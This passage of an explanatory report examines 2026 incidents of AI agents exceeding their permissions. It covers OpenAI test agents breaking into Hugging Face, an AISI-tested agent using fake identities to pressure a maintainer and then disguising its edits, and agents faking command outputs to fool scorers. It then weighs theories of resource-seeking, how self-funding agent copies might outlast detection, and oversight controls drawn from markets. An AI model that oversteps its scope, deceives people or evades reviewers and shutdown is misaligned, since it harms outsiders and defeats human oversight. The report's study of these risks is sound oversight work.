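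OpenAI's own report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's account of the motive is more convincing because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and many of those agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They expect that it made errors they didn't catch.

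According to both accounts, the agents pursued their assigned goal by forbidden means. The instructions clearly stated which flaw to use, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope.

### Fake identities on a public software project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In ten of the runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

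Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project, studied the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

Gaps and errors in the agents' instructions explain part of this behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also went outside the intended task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI has not established whether the agents always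 knew that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test, so it is unclear how much of the deception was a misunderstanding.

### Do most goals favour acquiring resources?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Money, computing power and freedom from interruption would help both an agent that sells tyres and one that proves theorems. If they are right, an agent with a harmless goal could still compete with people for resources.

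Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for idealised agents that always choose the best action for their goal. Suppose an agent can end up with one of four results, and its first move either commits it to one of them or keeps the other three open. If each result is equally likely to be the best for its goal, keeping three open is the better move for three goals out of four. Having money or access to a computer system often keeps more options open in the same way.

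However, trained agents aren't idealised, and developers don't pick goals at random. Getting resources also takes effort and may bring penalties. The benefit of a resource depends on how much it raises the agent's chance of success. An agent that already completes 99% of its orders for brake pads can gain at most one percentage point from a stolen password. But if an agent's task is impossible by legitimate means, and nothing in its training discouraged theft, even a 1% chance that a break-in would help could be enough for it to try.

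OpenAI's data fit this reasoning. The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. These are 22% of its 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

The Hugging Face attack supports the theory better than the other cases do. Agents with many different tasks sought the same things, such as passwords, administrator rights and a way onto the internet. They took over a computing environment rented by another company's customer and used it as a base. But they sought these things to pass the test, and there is little sign that they sought more for its own sake. One of the chief coordinators appears to have lost interest once the break-in produced no link to its target, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. When Hugging Face cancelled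 the stolen passwords, some agents noted the loss and waited.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. Bostrom argues that an agent will usually protect its ability to reach its goal. The agents' behaviour doesn't fit this well, unless they were pursuing a shared goal or had already given up on their own.

Habit is another possible explanation. During training, OpenAI's software had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded. Instead, it broke into the place where the program was stored, copied the program and received the reward. OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. An agent could learn from this that breaking in tends to be rewarded,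 and then do it without working out each time what the access would be useful for.

Cryptocurrency mining is weaker evidence for the theory, even though it looks like the clearest case of acquiring resources. The ROME team calls it one of the "instrumental side effects" of training, but an instrumental action should help the agent achieve something, and the team found that the agent's tasks didn't require mining. Nor does the team report that the agent planned to spend the money. The agent could also have been reproducing something from its training data, such as the mining programs that criminals run on hijacked servers.

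AISI's case gives the theory only modest support. The agent used the fake identities to solve the challenge, though it also left behind accounts that later agents found and used. The price-fixing in the vending simulations doesn't test the theory, because making money was the assigned goal.

### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The unauthorised actions in AISI's test began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the agent had been approaching strangers for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring to follow the test as it ran.

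OpenAI took much longer, although it had more warnings. The table follows its own account of the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the software server | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
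| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline and fixed the flaw |
| July 7–8 | Found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | Had restarted the tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents |

Nearly ten weeks passed between the first note and the discovery. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

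Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The alert of June 27 is the most instructive for firms that rely on a human on the loop, because it shows that a person who can stop an agent also has to recognise when to do so. The monitoring worked, and the staff who investigated discovered that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board until much later.

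The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Someone who checked the logs every morning might not have seen any of this until it was over.

### When agents share what they find

The message board let hundreds of agents use what one of them had found by luck. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a working password. If they work separately, on average only about one of them will get a password. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will have one.

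On July 10, one agent found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Another agent used the same method and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

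METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a lot more time. Some agents acted as managers. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this manager.

A reviewer who follows one agent at a time could easily miss an unauthorised project shared among several agents, because one agent may find a password and another may use it. Even a reviewer that is right most of the time offers less protection when many agents attempt harmful actions. If 20 agents each make one attempt and an automated reviewer has an 89% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If all 20 agents issued the same command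 and the reviewer always judged it the same way, it would stop all 20 attempts or none.

Checking an agent's work afterwards depends on records that the agent can't alter, but some agents developed a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts it received.

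Access can also outlast the agents that obtained it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control.

### Who was harmed?

The July attack mostly harmed outsiders. Agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and the rented computing environment. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it lost time and computing power in the clean-up and the pauses that followed. Under the review-cost rule, though, a firm would have had too little reason to prevent harm that fell mainly on others.

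ROME's mining mainly harmed its own developer, whereas in AISI's case people with no connection to the test had to protect themselves. The maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment, which kept it from doing damage. AISI has found no resulting harm but says it was sometimes narrowly avoided. The maintainer's refusal also supports human review, since he was judging one finished change from a stranger instead of the fiftieth routine command of the day.

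### Would this happen in ordinary work?

All three cases arose in tests or training, and in two cases the test asked agents to hack something. OpenAI and AISI had both disabled filters that block dangerous cyber activity. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, and the agents in those runs had not been trying to evade the reviewer.

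The cases also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because people rarely publish reports about agents that did their jobs. AISI does give its total, and 112 of its 122 runs had no unauthorised actions. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them, and the true share may be smaller. But the high participation among agents already on the board suggests that the rate can rise sharply once agents are in contact.

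Organisations are finding more cases as they look for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Without a count of runs without incidents, a longer list could reflect more misbehaviour or only better detection.

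Ordinary tasks can produce similar behaviour. The earliest attempt in OpenAI's account, on May 8, came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet. The task relied on online files the agent couldn't open, so it tried to break through the software server to reach them. Another agent in training had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set one. It took full control of the computer it was working on and changed the time. Neither agent could finish its work with the tools it had, and the shop's agent might face the same problem if a supplier's website stopped accepting its password.

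## Could an agent support itself without an owner?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computing that OpenAI paid for, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own tests. An agent that earned its own money and rented its own servers could not be stopped that way. Agents have already done some of what supporting themselves would require, but there is no good evidence that any agent has done all of it.

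### Paying, moving and changing without help

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such an agent would need. It describes a "self-sovereign agent" with four properties, which go beyond covering its own costs.

**Operational independence** means working without real-time human oversight. It is the least demanding of the four, since the bicycle shop's purchasing agent has it whenever it works through the night.

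**Resource autonomy** means earning money, holding it and spending it on whatever the agent needs to run. An agent could hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which, unlike a bank account, doesn't require an identified person behind it. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the money, and software can hold a key. The agent also needs suppliers that accept cryptocurrency, and some companies already sell servers and access to AI models for it.

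**Persistence** means surviving the loss of any one server or account. The agent has to start copies of itself elsewhere and give them its program, its notes and its access to money. But if every copy holds the key to the same wallet, anyone who seizes one copy can empty the wallet for all of them.

**Adaptive capability** is the ability to change methods when prices fall or a website changes its rules, and to undo changes that make things worse. If the shop's agent fails at this, its owner can fix it, but an agent without an owner would have to fix itself.

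Qu and colleagues arrange the properties in four levels, and at each level the agent becomes harder to stop.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools that a sponsor pays for | End the program or cancel its accounts |
| 2 | Pay its own costs | Shut down the server it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself elsewhere | Shut down copies faster than they appear |
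| 4 | Also change its own methods | The same, but the copies adjust to each countermeasure |

The paper calls agents at the top level a near-term possibility because the necessary parts already exist. But it also lists many barriers, including that small errors build up over long jobs and that an agent that rewrites its own instructions often breaks something that used to work. An earlier version, from March 2026, adds that websites try to detect and ban automated accounts and that an agent with money attracts scammers.

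The two versions differ on whether agents can earn enough to cover their costs. In March, Qu and colleagues wrote that agents did so on a range of tasks, according to benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index, which is based on real freelance projects. In April, they cited the same benchmark for an agent's success rate of 2.5%. At that rate, an agent needs an average of 40 attempts to complete one job acceptably. If each attempt costs $1 and clients pay only for acceptable work, a job must pay more than $40 to be profitable. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better, but Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive test that measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

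### When would a population of copies grow?

Suppose a copy of an agent earns $5 a day from small online jobs and spends $3 on computing, which leaves a surplus of $2. It runs for 30 days before someone finds and stops it, and starting a new copy costs $40. Over its life, it saves $60, enough for 1.5 successors. In general:

**successors per copy = daily surplus × days it runs / cost of a new copy**

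At 1.5 successors per copy, 100 copies become 150 in the next generation, then 225. If someone stops each copy after 15 days, each saves only $30, enough to fund 0.75 of a successor. The population then falls from 100 to 75, then 56, and after ten generations about six copies remain. With these numbers, a copy has to last 20 days to replace itself.

Competition for easy work can have the same effect as faster detection. If pay falls from $5 a day to $4 and costs stay the same, the daily surplus halves to $1, and a copy that lasts 30 days funds only 0.75 of a successor. This 20% pay cut reduces the copy's total surplus as much as halving its life would.

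The copies would also compete with each other for jobs, since they have the same skills. Suppose the easy work is worth $1,000 a day in total and no copy can earn more than $5 a day. Up to 200 copies can each earn the full $5. Beyond that, they have to split the $1,000, and growth stops at about 230 copies, when each earns about $4.33 a day and can only just replace itself. Agents with owners would compete for the same work, and an owner can subsidise an agent through a bad month.

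In this example, competition limits the number of copies but doesn't eliminate them, because the remaining copies earn more as others disappear. With detection after 15 days, they die out, because even a copy with all the work it can handle doesn't replace itself.

An agent could also steal computing power instead of paying for it, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency on its developer's servers. The surplus would then rise to $5 a day, and a copy would need to last only eight days. But the owners of the servers would have a reason to look for the agent, which they might not have if it paid its bills.

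Counting fractions of a successor also makes sense only if the copies can share money. A copy that has to fund its successors alone can buy one with its $60 and has $20 left over, while a copy with $30 can't buy any. A shared wallet solves this, but a thief or a court could then take all the copies' money at once.

### Agents that had to earn to keep running

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which agents had to keep themselves running on "energy" rather than real money. The experiment put six agents in each of 24 small simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it used its language model. In most of the worlds, an agent that reached zero stopped for good. Agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three were available each day, worth 14,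 22 and 34 units.

The day's three puzzles were worth 70 units in total, much more than the 18 units that six agents were charged daily. But the agents solved few of them. In the 12 main worlds, they earned 944 units from 62 puzzles, only about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 units they were charged. The average reward was about 15 units, so most of the solved puzzles must have been the easiest kind. The agents lasted 11 days on average, compared with the roughly eight days their starting energy alone would have lasted at the rate they used it.

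This doesn't show that agents can't support themselves in the real economy. Zhang and Shang invented the prices, and with rewards four times higher the agents would have roughly broken even. They wanted to know whether the agents would develop economic relationships, and the agents did. In the main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy to each other. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. When an elected agent assigned the puzzles, some agents promised work to others or traded votes for it. The elected agents also gave themselves a larger share of the puzzles than they got when puzzles were assigned at random.

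Zhang and Shang also tested whether agents try to keep running because they are instructed to. In four worlds, they removed the instruction to survive but kept the energy charges. The agents helped each other about as much as before, and all of them still ran out of energy. When running out no longer stopped an agent, transfers almost disappeared, but the agents kept competing for puzzles. So agents may compete for paid work even without an instruction to survive or a threat of being stopped.

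### Can an agent copy itself?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the skills an agent would need to spread to new computers. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in four areas: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's systems, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there.

UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the suite's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. In the earlier tests for *RepliBench*, models also had trouble passing the identity checks that financial companies use.

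UK AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible and tested each skill separately. A real agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, though it might be able to try again. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had not seen any of them try to copy themselves without being told to.

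Those results are old for this field, and UK AISI had posted no newer ones on self-replication by late October 2026. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents took over rented computing and left keys that others later used. The attack suggests that newer models are better at the harder steps, though those agents weren't trying to copy themselves. The tests also don't measure whether a copy could earn enough over several months to pay for its server.

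An agent can copy just the program around a model, instead of the model's weights, and buy access to the model from a company. This is cheap but lets the company cut the agent off. Or it can use an open-weight model, which anyone may download. No supplier could withdraw that model, but the agent would have to rent computers powerful enough to run it. UK AISI put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability.

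### An agent that bought a server with bitcoin

In February 2026, reports spread that an AI agent had rented a server, set up a "child" agent on it and bought the child access to AI models, paying in bitcoin. According to *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, "No human even knew it was happening."

The story comes from a report by Alby, a bitcoin wallet company. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to a podcast, identifies Roland Bewick, one of Alby's main developers, as the person behind the agent and describes the work as his own project. Alby (2026) calls it an "experiment". Bewick had built the system for this purpose, so at least one human knew that agents were meant to do this.

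Alby's accounts and the podcast notes describe what the agent spent but don't mention any earnings. Alby's *bitcoin payments in openclaw the fast and secure way* explains that a person usually gives the agent access to a wallet, so the money probably came from Bewick or his employer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and bought from two companies that take bitcoin without asking for identification. It also served Bewick's purposes. Jake, who interviewed him for another podcast, describes it as a personal assistant that can start other agents to handle email, programming and research.

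The experiment shows that an agent can pay for a server and start another agent without a bank account or identity documents. That is part of what an agent would need to persist. But both agents would have stopped when the bitcoin ran out, and Alby, which promotes payment tools for agents, had an interest in making the event sound important.

Other cases also began with someone else's money. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes giving an OpenClaw agent a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and access to paid services. The loss was nine times the deposit, so the wallet must have held much more by then. The owner says nobody had hacked or tricked the agent. After a mistake like that, an agent without an owner to refill its wallet would have to start again with nothing.

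Truth Terminal, an earlier chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became rich on paper. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. Relying on one speculative source of income is an unreliable way to pay for a server every month.

### Payments are not profits

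Companies are building payment systems for agents, and growing use of them could look like evidence that agents support themselves. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) describes one for very small bitcoin payments. When an agent requests paid data, the seller's server replies with a bill. The agent pays it and receives a cryptographic receipt.

The total value of such payments doesn't show how much agents earn. If two agents pass the same dollar back and forth 1,000 times a day, they record $1,000 in payments, earn nothing and pay 1,000 transaction fees. Most payments by a purchasing agent are its owner's spending.

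Even real revenue can be misleading. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim on LinkedIn that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run. If the agent had used that model around the clock, it would have spent about $168, leaving about $32 for all other expenses, including the developer's time, which would have cost far more.

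The larger companies are also designing their payment tools to keep an owner in control. AWS's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* recommends that agents pay only within limits that are approved in advance and that they can't raise themselves. An agent with such a wallet can work unsupervised, but it can't become independent of its owner.

### Can software own anything?

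The law doesn't recognise software as a person, so an agent can't legally own money, rent a server or sue a client who refuses to pay. It can still control a cryptocurrency wallet, because the wallet works for anyone who has the key.

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around the legal problem in 2014. Someone sets up a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the software decides. That person then leaves, so the company has no members. The software now controls a company that can own property and make contracts. A model law that many US states follow normally dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Fagan also cites Bayern's point that a bank account could in principle work without a named holder, if the bank accepted instructions from anyone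 with the passcode.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted in 2018 that the method could work and found this alarming. Governments often can't tell who controls a company, and a company can move to a place with looser rules. LoPucki expected companies run by software to be most successful at crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the law and doubted that courts would let a company run with no people behind it. Even if Bayern is right, a cautious supplier or bank might refuse to deal with such a company.

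Fagan asks who should own an agent that has lost its owner. He would normally treat an agent that can be traced to its creator as the creator's property, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If nobody can trace the agent, and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, he would give it to the first person who breaks its encryption and takes control. He worries that ownerless agents would otherwise pay no tax and undercut businesses that do.

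A rule that rewards the first taker works only if the agent is worth taking. Few people would spend days breaking into an agent that makes $2 a day. Fagan therefore suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty when capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth. A bounty would also speed up detection, and in the earlier example faster detection eliminates the population.

### Who would let one go?

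A firm has no competitive reason to give up an agent's profits, but a developer could release an agent and still take a share of what it earns. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings between the developer and the agent's copies. Each copy can keep everything it earns. All the copies can share a wallet with the developer, who can then stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy can keep its own wallet and send part of its surplus to the developer, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

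The tax would slow the agent's spread. With a surplus of $2 a day and a life of 30 days, a copy can replace itself only if it keeps at least two-thirds of its surplus, so the population will shrink if the developer takes more than a third. The payments could also help investigators find the developer, who might then be held responsible for what the copies do.

Qu and colleagues argue that developers could still profit from making agents more independent, because banning one account or closing one server would no longer stop the business. But an owner can get much of that protection by using several hosting companies and keeping the keys. Independence from the owner adds little unless the owner wants to avoid taxes or blame.

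People with other motives are more likely to release one. Some want agents to be independent on principle. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for example, proposes agents that own assets and have identities "independent of any human operator". Others may do it as an experiment, and Qu and colleagues compare them to the people who started Bitcoin. A criminal might accept a smaller share of the profit to be harder to catch. An agent could also lose its owner without anyone deciding to release it, if the owner died or lost interest while it was still earning.

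There are probably few such people. How much that matters depends on how many successors each copy produces on average. At 0.75, each release leads to an average of four copies before the line dies out, so 100 releases would produce only about 400. At 1.5, a single release could start a line that keeps growing.

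## What could take the place of step-by-step approval?

In stock and futures markets, people stopped approving individual orders long ago. Programs place them in fractions of a second, within limits people set beforehand. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show how this can fail and what firms and regulators can do about it.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in a little over half an hour. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly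 the sale finished.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If nervous traders then pass contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, it sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy. The fund's program sold more as volume rose, according to CNNMoney (2010), and sold about 35,000 contracts in under 14 minutes. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the fund had started a similar sale within the previous year, using a program that also adjusted for price and time, with people handling some of the trades. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took five hours, so the program on May 6 sold about ten times as fast.

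Firms whose business is to buy from sellers and quickly resell never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Duffy (2010), in Senate testimony on behalf of the exchange, put the rebound at more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in three minutes. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one case isn't enough to prove that it caused the recovery.

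The pause did not cover individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

The fund's program had followed its instructions. If it had asked for permission, the staff would probably have approved each order, since each was a small part of a sale they wanted. Their instructions didn't include a price at which the program should stop selling.

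### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces a malfunction at Knight Capital to a missed server. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. In July 2012, it installed new code on its order router, the program that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, but a technician forgot one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned it on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function since.

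On August 1, the eighth server began to fill 212 small customer orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

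Knight had humans on the loop. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up as the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the shares had a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight's positions would have passed it in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. While the router kept trading, the staff looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there as well.

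Like the OpenAI staff who investigated the June 27 alert, Knight's staff could have stopped the system but did not understand what they were seeing. Knight's software had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as warnings, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

### Limits, shutdowns and market-wide halts

The SEC's main rule on automated orders dates from November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that appear to have the wrong price or size, seem to duplicate other orders, or would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but didn't adequately check them as they left. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that enter the router with those that leave it, which would have revealed that 212 had gone in and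 millions had come out.

A shutdown control stops a program that is behaving abnormally. One of Knight's trading groups had software that automatically halted certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The router had nothing similar, and the staff had no instructions on when to disconnect it.

Exchanges also have their own controls, which work even when a broker's fail. After the Flash Crash, they began to pause trading in a large company's shares if their price moved sharply within five minutes. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a single mistaken trade could set off such a pause, because the pause came only after a trade at an extreme price. In 2013, the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. For all but the cheapest shares, the band extends 5%, 10% or 20% either side of the average price over the previous five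 minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Trading across the whole market also halts when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow was down about 9% after its steepest five minutes, according to figures from Schapiro (2010), then the head of the SEC, so trading was not halted. Regulators have had to keep adjusting these rules. In 2019, the SEC approved the eighteenth amendment to the plan behind the price bands (*Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2019).

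### Orders are easier to check than decisions

The bicycle shop could adopt most of the controls that Knight lacked. Its software could compare each order with last spring's sales and hold an order for 1,200 tyres if the shop had sold 150. A monthly cap would stop the agent from spending $9,000 on orders that are each too small to need the owner's approval. The software could also freeze the card after several refused payments at night and leave the owner to resolve the problem in the morning.

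These controls work because an order has a price and a quantity. A job offer, or an email promising to buy from only one supplier, may contain no number that reveals a mistake. Spending fell when the agent at Andon Labs' café stopped ordering fresh food, so no spending limit would have blocked that decision. Software can check a decision against a rule only if someone has thought of the rule.

Orders for shares also pass through a registered broker and an exchange, so someone can check them and halt trading. An AI agent can act through email, websites and rented servers, and nobody can pause all of them for five seconds. Exchanges can also cancel some trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a leak of customers' addresses.

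A limit inside each firm can also fail to catch a mistake that many firms make at once. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of the same agent may make the same errors in many companies, so that the errors add up instead of averaging out. If 1,000 shops use the same agent and it orders 20% too many tyres for each, the extra order is unlikely to exceed any shop's limit, but the wholesalers will run out. In financial markets, the exchange can see the combined effect, but most other industries have nobody in that position.

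### Seven substitutes for approval

The table compares the main substitutes.

| Substitute | What it can stop | Cost to the firm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and permission limits | Actions above a set amount or outside the allowed tools | Low, apart from good actions it blocks | Long use in trading; weak where no number reveals the mistake |
| Automated review | Actions that look dangerous | Computing, and good actions it blocks | 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test |
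| Human approval of plans and irreversible acts | Bad plans and a few very costly mistakes | Some staff time and delay | People reject many plans, but their catch rate is unknown |
| Sampled audits | Faults that keep recurring | Staff time, in proportion to the sample | Sound arithmetic, little testing on agents |
| Identity and registration | Harm that nobody can trace | Fees and record-keeping | Long use for people and companies, little for agents |
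| Compulsory insurance or bonds | Carelessness by firms that couldn't pay for the harm | A premium or a deposit | Few past claims involving AI |
| Liability or taxes | Carelessness that harms outsiders | Compensation or tax | Mostly theory and a few court cases |

Limits, automated review and human approval can block an action before it happens. Registration, insurance and liability instead make carelessness more expensive, and they reduce harm only if the firm responds by adopting a control that works.

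**Choosing what a person approves.** A user can list the actions that need approval (Anthropic's example is sending an invitation) or let the agent decide when to ask. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval in only 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments, and an agent that doesn't recognise a danger won't ask about it.

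Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which the AI decided alone whenever it was confident enough. This came close to the best possible arrangement. But fact-checking answers can be compared with the truth, so people can learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. A shop may not learn for months whether its agent was right to be confident about a supplier.

They also describe a model of who should have the last word. Each reviewer's score is the chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing a new one, and reviewers with higher scores should decide later. Suppose software corrects 80% of errors but spoils 4% of good decisions, for a score of 20. A person who corrects 60% and spoils 2% scores 30, so the person should go last despite correcting fewer errors. A firm can't calculate this score for auto mode because Anthropic hasn't published how many good commands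 auto mode blocks.

**Audits.** Suppose 50 of the shop's orders are harmful. If the owner checks a random 5% of all orders, she has a 92% chance of checking at least one harmful order. If only one order is harmful, the chance is 5%. Audits are therefore much better at finding a recurring problem than at preventing a rare disaster. Regulators could also audit firms, but the penalty has to make up for the low chance of being caught. In the earlier example, a firm gained about $33,000 by dropping its reviewer. If inspectors visit one firm in 20, the fine must exceed $660,000 to remove that gain, and a small firm might not be able to pay it.

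**Bonds and insurance.** A bond is money that a firm deposits in advance and loses if its agent does harm. In the earlier example, an agent had a 1% yearly chance of causing $5 million of damage, and the firm had reason to hire a $10,000 reviewer only if it stood to lose more than $2 million. A bond of that size would provide the incentive, but at 5% interest it would cost $100,000 a year, ten times as much as the reviewer. Correctly priced insurance would cost $25,000 a year if the firm hired the reviewer, so it is the better choice for rare, large losses. Bonds make more sense for small, frequent losses, where the deposit can be modest.

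**Liability and taxes.** Catalini and colleagues express the firm's choice as a formula. The firm picks the amount of checking that minimises

**cost of checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L**

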